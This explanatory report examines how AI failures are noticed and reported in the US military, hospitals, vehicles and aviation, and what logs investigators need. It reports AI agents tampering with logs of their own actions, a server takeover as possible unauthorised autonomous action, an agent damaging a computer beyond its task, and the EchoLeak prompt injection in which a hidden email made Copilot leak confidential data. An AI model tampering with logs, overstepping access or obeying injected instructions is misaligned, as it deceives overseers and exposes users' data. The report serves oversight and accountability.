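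The Chief Digital and AI Office has a better chance of finding a pattern because people across the department use its platforms. To find one, it would have to look at the platforms' answers rather than usage figures, since use can grow whether the answers are right or wrong.

The test office might have caught the fault before the model reached the officer if its tests had included European-format dates. But it mainly evaluates systems before the forces rely on them, and in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half.

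Auditors arrive much later and usually examine management. In 2022, the GAO reported weaknesses in the department's inventory of its AI projects. An auditor could well discover that the officer's unit keeps no log of the model's answers, but would be unlikely to find the wrong date. Congressional committees depend even more on others, because they mostly learn what the department chooses or has to tell them.

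In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the department to form a team to assess the AI models it uses, with a common framework due by June 2027. The act also set up a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring on weapon platforms. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would add at least three platforms to the demonstration. But the demonstration is part of an effort to protect weapons from cyberattacks, so it may do little to catch a model's own mistakes.

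### What the civilian rules leave out

Companies and civilian agencies must follow rules that can require someone to look for problems, but many of those rules do not apply to national security.

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that are on the market or in use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as defence ministries. If an army and a bank buy the same system, the Act still covers the bank's use. The EU had little power to regulate further because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

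In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 tells agencies to monitor their "high-impact" AI while it is in use. The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, meaning the government systems used for intelligence, military command or weapons. It can apply when the Defense Department uses a model to screen applicants for civilian jobs, but not when a logistics officer uses the same model on a classified network. The department and the intelligence agencies also do not have to publish lists of their AI uses, as civilian agencies do.

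There are good reasons for some of this, since a public list of military AI systems would show an enemy what to attack, and a public fault report would show how. But these reasons only justify keeping the reports inside the government, where officials with clearances could still write and read them.

Some allies have written monitoring into their military rules. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, in wording very similar to the Pentagon's 2020 principles. Britain's Ministry of Defence has a more detailed directive, JSP 936, from November 2024. It covers AI systems throughout their working lives and makes named senior officers responsible for them. Neither NATO nor Britain appears to publish figures on what this monitoring has found.

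### What Memorandum 11 requires

The main US policy is now the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It applies to the department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaces President Biden's October 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

That guidance included a framework that lasted about 19 months. It required agencies to monitor their high-impact AI systems regularly, list those uses every year, and give staff a way to report unsafe or anomalous behaviour. Officials could waive some of the requirements, and the lists could stay classified, so outsiders had little way to check whether agencies did the monitoring.

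Memorandum 11 mentions monitoring mainly in a definition. It requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An agency could therefore meet this requirement by adopting a system that can be monitored, even if nobody reads its logs.

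The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting, analysing and recovering from degraded performance or data loss, whether caused by an attack or a technical malfunction. The misread date would probably count. But the term appears nowhere else in the published text, which gives no office the task. The drafters may have deleted a passage that used the term and left the definition behind, or the term may be meant for the classified annex that the memorandum orders.

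Commanders and agency heads remain "responsible and accountable" under the memorandum. In context, this refers to obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A commander whose staff use a model to watch Americans unlawfully has clearly failed to meet those obligations. The passage doesn't settle whether a commander has also failed if nobody notices for a year that the model is giving wrong dates.

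The instructions about suppliers are firmer. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This rules out the remote switch that the department feared Anthropic might have, but would still allow cleared Anthropic staff to read Claude Gov's risk scores.

Agencies must also generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. If an agency head makes an exception, the White House must receive a written report within 30 days. The published text sets no such deadline for reporting a model that malfunctions.

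More detailed reporting rules may exist by now. The memorandum ordered three documents within 90 days, by 3 September 2026:

- an update of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons;
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements";
- the classified annex.

The governance policy is the most important of these for monitoring. It should follow M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so it could bring back a duty to monitor AI in use. Two further documents, a joint strategy for managing AI risks and a set of standard testing methods, were due by 3 October.

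The updated weapons directive does not appear to have been published. In June, the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the directive soon and thought it might radically change the US approach to AI in warfare (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The public would not necessarily learn of the other two documents, because the annex is classified and the government can also restrict the governance policy.

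Readers of the memorandum disagree about its direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a shift towards caution compared with the administration's earlier policy, which gave AI companies considerable freedom. Both can be right, because the memorandum tightens the government's control over its suppliers. However, the published text requires less monitoring than the 2024 framework did and leaves the rest to documents that outsiders may never see.

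### A thousand targets in a day

Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, shows how much the military already relies on these systems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff used the model through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. By Pentagon figures, the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book on Project Maven, which reports that the programme has since reached 5,000 targets in a single day.

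Anthropic could not see any of this, so people in the military had to catch any bad suggestions. The totals alone don't show whether they had time. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, which is four people working around the clock for a day. For 5,000 targets it would take about 18 people. Central Command could easily find that many, but five minutes may be enough to check that coordinates match a photograph and far too little to establish who is inside a building.

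The published totals give only the numbers of targets and strikes. The share of the model's suggestions that staff rejected would also be useful. If staff rejected 10% in the first week and 1% in the fifth, either the suggestions had improved or staff had begun to approve them with little scrutiny. An inspector with access to the logs could find out which by rechecking a sample.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that the department's ability to evaluate AI has not kept pace with its use. On 1 May the department increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in test facilities, staff or legal capacity. A January strategy calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of release. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing requirements not set by law. The department then missed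 its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

They worry particularly about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. When a model presents exact coordinates in a ranked list, its output can look more certain than it should. Automation bias is a problem for monitoring as well as targeting, because operators are the people most likely to notice an error.

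Some of their evidence is weaker. They cite a 2025 benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it tested older models and did not test targeting. They attribute the one-month deadline to Memorandum 11, whose published text calls only for access to frontier models "without delay". They also fault the memorandum for not naming an office responsible for assurance, the work of ensuring that a system is reliable and under control. The memorandum does name the officials who must write the assurance strategy and the testing methods, but it leaves open who will do the work once those documents exist.

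In its January strategy, the department says that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models. If an opponent can find and strike targets in minutes, a US force that takes hours may lose people while it waits for a test report. Memorandum 11 adds that precise AI-supported operations can reduce harm to civilians and calls for rigorous testing alongside rapid adoption.

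This is a serious argument for shorter tests before deployment, but a much weaker one against monitoring afterwards, which need not delay deployment. The less time the department spends testing a model, the more faults it will have to find once the model is in use.

The existing weapons policy, Directive 3000.09, might not help here because it covers weapons that can select and attack targets with some degree of autonomy. A model that recommends a target to a person is not such a weapon, even if the person nearly always agrees. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) finds that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means and recommends updating the definitions. The House draft would avoid part of the problem by also requiring a policy for systems that recommend or materially influence decisions about force, with rules on "auditability,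 traceability, and accountability".

### Reports from inside the department

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee draft comes closest to creating the missing office. It would make one official responsible for receiving reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities, looking for recurring faults and sending alerts. Troops, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make good-faith reports through a protected channel.

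If the logistics officer reported the misread date under this system, it would work roughly like this:

1. The official decides whether the report counts. An incident includes unintended harm, a serious loss of performance, and a near miss that could have caused significant harm. One wrong permit date might be too minor. But a "systemic issue" that could lead to unintended behaviour counts as a vulnerability, and a model that regularly confuses day and month would probably qualify.
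2. The official obtains the relevant logs and information about the model.
3. The official decides whether the problem needs a response from the local unit, from the programme that runs the system, or from the whole department.
4. If the whole department has to respond, there must be a written plan to correct the fault. Somebody must also confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place before people continue to use the system.

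The official would also send Congress an unclassified report every year from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents reported and the main trends, with a classified annex if necessary. The public might then learn for the first time roughly how many AI failures the US military records in a year.

This programme would be especially useful for faults that many units each encounter once, but less useful for faults that nobody recognises. The draft gives the official a way to obtain logs, but section 1501 does not require units to keep any. The section calls for sharing lessons "as appropriate", which does not clearly require the official to tell the developer.

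The protection for people who report is also limited. Wiley notes that the draft rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", so a contractor might fear that the department would find another reason to punish it. Wiley also warns that broad reporting could make companies reluctant to share unfinished models with the government. The firm advises government contractors, so it has reason to emphasise their burdens, but the concern is plausible. Companies would have less to fear if the rules defined more precisely which faults in an unfinished model they had to report.

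### Reports from the contractors

U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, has stricter rules for the most dangerous uses of AI, including recommending targets for lethal operations. It would therefore cover the way Central Command used Claude in Iran. Before such a system went into operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had logs good enough for an investigation and a way to monitor it continuously after deployment. Staff would also need a procedure for reporting strange outputs, and someone would need the practical ability to stop the system.

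The permit date would probably fall outside these rules. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions "mission-critical logistics", but logistics isn't on the list of uses that the secretary must designate, so checking permits would qualify only if the secretary added it.

A separate part of the bill would require companies that supply frontier models to report certain incidents to the department. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report events such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data. They would have seven days from discovery to report serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", which includes deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action.

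A developer that can't see into the classified network, such as Anthropic, could not discover a fault that appears only there, so it could report nothing and still comply fully with the bill. The duty might even encourage suppliers to avoid looking for problems, because the reporting deadline starts running only when a company discovers one. If OpenAI's cleared staff can see as much as the company suggests, it would have more to report about the same kind of use.

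The duty would still produce useful warnings, since it covers any model the contractor develops, including those it runs for commercial customers or tests internally. For example, OpenAI staff discovered a server takeover on 5 July 2026. If that counted as unauthorised autonomous action, the company would have had until 12 July to tell the department. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, so a prompt report could have arrived in time, but one sent on the last day would have been too late.

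Other companies may be able to fill part of the gap on classified networks. The bill applies to any entity that "develops or provides" a frontier model under a covered contract, which could include a company such as Palantir if it supplies Claude as part of its own platform. Such a company may see more of what happens on those networks than Anthropic does, depending on its contract and on who runs the system.

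The bill also covers problems that the department finds itself. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees within seven days of discovering a covered incident, but the bill would not require the department to inform the model's developer. If Claude Gov behaved deceptively during an operation, members of Congress could therefore know about it before anyone who could retrain the model.

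### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Neither proposal was law in early December. The subcommittee published section 1501 in late May as part of the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

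The House Armed Services Committee released a final 4,110-page text of the FY2027 defence authorisation bill on 8 December. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reports that the House and Senate still seemed to be taking different approaches, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation. Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year since 1961, so some version will probably become law.

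Section 1501 may not be enacted in its original form. For example, the May draft would have required a senior official to certify the department's research budgets, but the contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to budget "guidance". Congress could also weaken or drop the incident programme.

Gillibrand's bill appears to have gone no further than its introduction. Bills like this often become law only when Congress adds parts of them to the annual defence act. The idea has some wider support. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026), published in October, described a Senate proposal from both parties for new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027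 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

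## How are failures noticed in hospitals, vehicles and aircraft?

After decades of practice, airlines have become very good at finding faults in machines that can kill people. Hospitals and carmakers have more trouble finding faults in AI, for reasons that apply to many other safety-critical systems.

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a system, and its manufacturer may need fresh approval for a major change. The system can therefore stay the same while the people it serves change. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that moves from New York to California, where adults tend to have different chronic illnesses. The tool would be unchanged, but it could be wrong more often. Updates can also introduce new faults. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of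 approved AI devices for radiology had received new software versions.

Like the military, hospitals and industrial plants isolate some equipment from the internet. At the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, for example, a generative AI tool that searches technical documents runs on computers at the site. The tool doesn't control the reactor, but if a search misses a relevant document, the engineer may never find out. Faults can be easier to see when AI controls a physical process. In 2022 an AI system from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran part of a chemical plant for 35 days while instruments continuously measured the results.

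In medicine, it often takes time to find out whether a diagnosis was right. If an AI tool misses a small tumour on a scan, the result looks like any other clear scan until the patient falls ill, perhaps a year later and at a different hospital.

When something goes wrong, it is easy to blame the person using the system. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of reports to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic attributed some of these to "user confusion" and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. The company declined to explain fully what had happened in each case, so outsiders can't check whether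 it is right.

### How many hospitals check their AI

In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records, for instance to estimate which patients were likely to get worse. The figure comes from Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, who analysed a national survey of hospitals with a 51% response rate. They also report how many of the 1,587 hospitals that used predictive AI were checking it:

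| Type of check | Checked at least some models | Checked all or most models | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after introduction | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Few hospitals said they checked nothing. For accuracy, 82% checked and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3%. But the survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone checks a model, the hospital probably has no reliable way to act on what a check finds.

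The survey also can't show how good the checks were, because a hospital that compared predictions with outcomes once would count the same as one that does so every month. An earlier study, summarised by MedTech Dive, found that 61% of the 1,696 hospitals using predictive models in 2023 had tested the models' accuracy on their own data. Chang and colleagues give 80% for the same year, or 63% counting only hospitals that checked all or most of their models. The figures probably differ mainly because the two analyses counted different things as a check.

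Large hospitals and those that belonged to a hospital group were more likely to check their predictive AI. A small rural hospital may have nobody with the time or training to do this, even though its patients may differ most from those whose data trained the model. In 74% of hospitals, more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, which could mean that several groups look for faults or that each leaves the job to another.

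These figures don't cover generative AI, the fastest-growing kind. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was turning recordings of doctors' conversations with patients into clinical notes. Hospitals can check a predicted risk against what later happens to the patient, but they have no similar outcome for checking whether a note left out an allergy the patient mentioned. The doctor has to notice the omission when reading the note, or someone has to check the recording, if the hospital kept it.

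### A sepsis warning that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, the largest US supplier of patient-record software, sold hospitals a model that warned staff when a patient seemed likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it on more than 38,000 hospital stays.

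The researchers measured how often the model gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model scores 1 on this measure, and guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* uses this result to show why hospitals should test models on their own patients. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all patients in the study. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

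Like the bank's wrong date, any single failure could easily have looked to a doctor like a one-off. The researchers found the weakness because they could compare thousands of predictions with what happened to the patients. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

Even that comparison becomes harder when staff act on the alerts. If a nurse responds to a warning and early antibiotics stop the infection, the patient may never meet the definition of sepsis, and the correct warning will look like a false alarm. Some hospitals avoid this by first recording a new model's predictions without showing them to staff.

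### What reaches the medical regulator

Epic sold its sepsis model as part of its records software, without FDA authorisation as a medical device. Manufacturers of authorised devices must report any death or serious injury that a device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Doctors and patients can report too. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

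Babic and colleagues found 943 reports for a set of 823 AI devices, covering the years 2010 to 2023. Most of the devices had no reports, while two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594. This doesn't show that the two were unusually dangerous, since nobody knows how often people used each device, and the manufacturers of these two may have been more diligent about reporting. In another sample, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 489 adverse events, all from 36 devices, which were 5.2% of the devices it examined.

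The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% gave no date, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Only two reports recorded a death, and the text of both indicated that the device was not responsible.

More fundamentally, some AI faults can't appear in a report about one patient. Suppose a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 have it. The tool is badly wrong, because about 80 would have the disease if its estimates were accurate. But no single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since each one allows a 20% chance that the patient doesn't have the disease. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also send the FDA regular updates on how their devices perform and on changes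 in where and how people use them.

Near misses are also rarely reported. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses. A doctor who notices a wrong result and disregards it has little reason to report it.

The reports can still reveal possible problems. The Reuters investigation found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One of the products, the TruDi Navigation System, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and at least 100 in the four years afterwards. The system's current owner says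 no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. The reports can't establish whether the AI contributed, because they don't show how many operations used the system or what the AI was doing at the time.

Recalls give firmer evidence that something was wrong. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 43 of 903 AI devices had been recalled, typically about 15 months after authorisation. Of the 31 devices with reported usage problems, meaning that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, 12 (39%) had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the other devices. The numbers are small, but they suggest that "user error" is often worth investigating as a possible fault in the product.

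The FDA has fewer people to check AI models in medical devices. According to Reuters, a unit with about 40 AI scientists lost around 15 of them in early 2025. The unit's scientists had tried to "break" the models and checked whether their performance declined over time.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), in Becker's Hospital Review, describes how physicians' checks loosen as the number of patients grows. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

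This is a sensible way to catch common mistakes early, when they have affected few people, but it is much weaker against rare ones. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is only about a 39% chance that the first 500 patients will include such a case. A physician who reviews the decisions may also have only the information the AI had. If a patient forgot to mention a pregnancy, the prescription could look correct to the physician.

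Utah also limits the possible harm by restricting the AI to a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. These are generally less dangerous than pills, so the restriction offers some protection even if nobody notices a mistake. The state already lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications, where a missed mistake could do more harm.

### How the car regulator learns of a crash

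Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving two kinds of system. An automated driving system, like the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A "Level 2" driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout.

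NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report a crash if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A system may hand control back to the driver just before an impact, and without the 30-second rule, a company could then say a human was driving.

Companies have five days to report crashes in which someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or an airbag inflates. For fully automated systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report, generally if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

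The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash, which can be a signal from the car, a lawsuit or a newspaper article. The company can't delay by first checking whether the account is true. But whether it hears about the crash at all depends heavily on telemetry, the data that a vehicle sends back to its manufacturer or operator.

A robotaxi company usually learns of a crash almost at once because its cars have many sensors and a data connection. A privately owned car with driver assistance may send its manufacturer very little data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch, and even then the owner may not mention that the system was on. A manufacturer with good telemetry can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often. Companies also don't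 have to report how far their vehicles travel, so the published figures give no crash rate.

NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025. Before then, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to send an update. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often took several days to begin. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after especially notable crashes. NHTSA stopped requiring most duplicate reports, because they had rarely helped its investigations. It also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. It expects the paperwork to fall from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

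The longer deadline probably does little harm, since a regulator looking for a pattern can usually wait four more days. Losing the towed-vehicle reports could do more harm if a fault tends to cause minor crashes before a fatal one.

The order also covers only crashes. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without causing a collision, the order doesn't require its operator to report it. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency's head saw a "clear pattern" of such interference. The public can report these events to NHTSA, and a fire crew is unusually likely to notice and complain. If a car brakes late and narrowly misses a cyclist, it may be that nobody notices unless the operator searches the records.

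### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had excellent records, including video, of the crash in which one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time staff met regulators the next day, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. Staff played the video for officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but did not mention the dragging. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. California's vehicle regulator learned of it from another agency and suspended Cruise's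 driverless permits on 24 October 2023.

The law firm did not find that Cruise had intended to mislead the regulators. But in a later settlement with federal prosecutors, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA separately imposed a $1.5 million penalty.

The crash order produced a report within a day, and the threat of prosecution gave Cruise a reason to be honest. But Cruise chose what to include, and it left out the dragging, which revealed the most about the software. Someone who saw the full video could correct the account. A regulator that receives only a summary of a failure may have no reason to ask for the recording.

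### How aviation finds its faults

An airliner carries two recorders built to survive a crash and a fire. One stores flight data, such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls, and the other stores cockpit sound. Airlines also analyse data from ordinary flights, so they can notice a problem, such as pilots repeatedly landing too fast at a certain airport, before anyone gets hurt.

A recording is useful to investigators only if it still exists when they need it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The plane landed safely, but nobody switched off the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the two hours of sound that investigators wanted. Congress has since required recorders that keep 25 hours. Developers that delete conversations after 30 days have a similar problem when a fault is discovered after the relevant conversations have been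 deleted.

After a serious accident, an independent body takes charge of the recorders. In the United States this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and licenses pilots. The separation matters because the FAA's mistakes may have contributed to the crash. The manufacturer and airline supply experts, but the NTSB controls the investigation and publishes its findings. Under international rules, the sole purpose of such investigations is to prevent accidents, and courts and other authorities decide who is to blame.

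Aviation has a separate channel for reporting near misses, which grew out of a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

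The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic can now send NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the sender with questions. They then remove the names and return the part of the form that identifies the sender. They warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards and put the anonymous accounts in a public database.

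The FAA generally waives the penalty if a person broke a rule unintentionally and sent a report within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The programme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but like the AI incident databases, it can't show how often a problem occurs.

Even aviation's monitoring can fail. In October 2018, software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a faulty sensor. The crew landed safely, but their written report left out some of the most alarming symptoms. The same plane crashed the next morning, killing 189 people. Its flight recorders helped investigators identify the software's role within weeks, yet regulators let the model keep flying until a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport. The NTSB later found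 85 very close encounters between planes and helicopters there in about three years of earlier data, which nobody with authority had acted on in time.

### What general-purpose AI lacks

| What helps in aviation | The position for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| The law requires recorders, and crews can't rewrite the flight data | Logging depends largely on contracts and settings, and OpenAI's agents tampered with logs of their own actions |
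| An independent agency can take the evidence and question staff | Outside investigators mostly need the company's permission |
| A crash is obvious | A wrong answer can look like a right one |
| Reporting can protect a pilot's licence | Most users have no licence to lose and gain little by reporting |
| Regulators know who operates each type of aircraft and can order repairs | Nobody has a full list of who runs an open-weight model |
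| Airlines count their flights, so investigators can calculate accident rates | Companies rarely publish enough about use to calculate a failure rate |

Some of these differences are legal and could change. For example, the EU's AI Act will require logs for certain high-risk systems once those duties take effect. Other differences come from the technology. An airliner does one job, and engineers largely agree on what it should do at each moment of a flight. A general-purpose model may draft a poem and then read a permit, so investigators would need a different standard for each task.

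Privacy is also a harder problem for AI than in aviation. Pilots fought for strict limits on who may hear cockpit recordings, even though these capture only a few professionals at work, whereas a chatbot's logs can cover the private conversations of millions of people.

Aviation's arrangement with pilots would also be difficult to copy. The FAA can offer pilots leniency for reporting because it could otherwise punish them. A bank clerk who reports that an AI system misread a date faces no such penalty, and may worry more about annoying a manager or spending an afternoon on a form. The clerk would need protection from the employer, a very short form and some sign that reports lead to fixes.

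## What should be logged, and who should hold the logs?

Suppose an agent, rather than a clerk, had made the mistake that led the bank to freeze a customer's account. In December 2026 the agent read 3 April as 4 March on a scanned permit, and the following March it froze the account and wrote to the customer. If the bank kept only the letter, it would know what had gone wrong but not why, so it couldn't tell whether to correct its own software or complain to the model's developer.

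### What an investigator would need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of failures by AI agents into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its system prompt and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent makes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term "cognitive error" describes the agent's behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

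Any of these could explain the frozen account. Training may have left the model with a habit of reading dates the American way, the scan may have been too blurred to show which country issued the permit, or the model may have overlooked a country name that was perfectly legible. Retraining the model might cure the habit but would do nothing for a blurred scan. To find the cause, an investigator would need most of these records:

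| Record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the bank can rerun the request on the same model |
| Instructions, including the system prompt | Whether somebody had told the agent to read dates month-first |
| Inputs | Whether the scan was legible and showed the issuing country |
| Tool calls and their results | Whether the wrong date came from the scan or from another database |
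| Permissions | Why the agent was able to freeze an account |
| Outputs and any written reasoning | Where 3 April became 4 March |
| Human approvals | Whether a clerk agreed to the freeze |
| Times and identifiers | What happened in which order, and which other accounts the same version handled |

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping separate logs for the model and for each piece of software around it. Separate logs could show, for example, that the model read a date correctly but a program that reformats dates then swapped the day and month. They also recommend recording the state of each tool before and after the agent uses it. Otherwise the log might show that the agent entered a new expiry date but not which date it replaced.

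Permissions matter because an agent can do damage well outside its task. Ezell and colleagues cite a case in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made changes that left the computer unusable. An investigator would want to know what the user had asked for and what the agent's permissions allowed it to do.

To rerun a request, an investigator needs the exact model version and settings, including those that control randomness. A version number is of little use if the developer has deleted that version, so somebody has to keep the model as well as the log.

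EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little outsiders can work out without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the weakness after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's, or had recognized the difference and followed them anyway. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the fix addresses the cause.

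### Recording what people decided

Some of the most useful log entries record human decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep these in the same log as technical events. When a manager approves a new model version, the entry gives the manager's name, the reason, the permitted uses and any conditions. A waiver, which lets a team skip one of the usual controls, gets its own entry.

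A bank customer might follow an AI assistant's mortgage advice and later learn that the product was unsuitable. In many organisations, the records of which version was running and who had approved it would be scattered across software tools and emails. With a single log, the bank wouldn't have to piece these facts together. The bank would still have to interview staff, because the order of events doesn't show which one caused the bad advice.

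*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs miss many failures that arise between people and AI, such as confusion over who was supposed to check what. An entry showing that a clerk approved the freeze at 09:20 looks the same whether the clerk studied the scan or clicked without looking. The bank could also record whether the clerk opened the scan and for how long. That would help an investigator but also let the bank watch its staff closely. Ojewale and colleagues warn against using logs to justify surveillance of workers.

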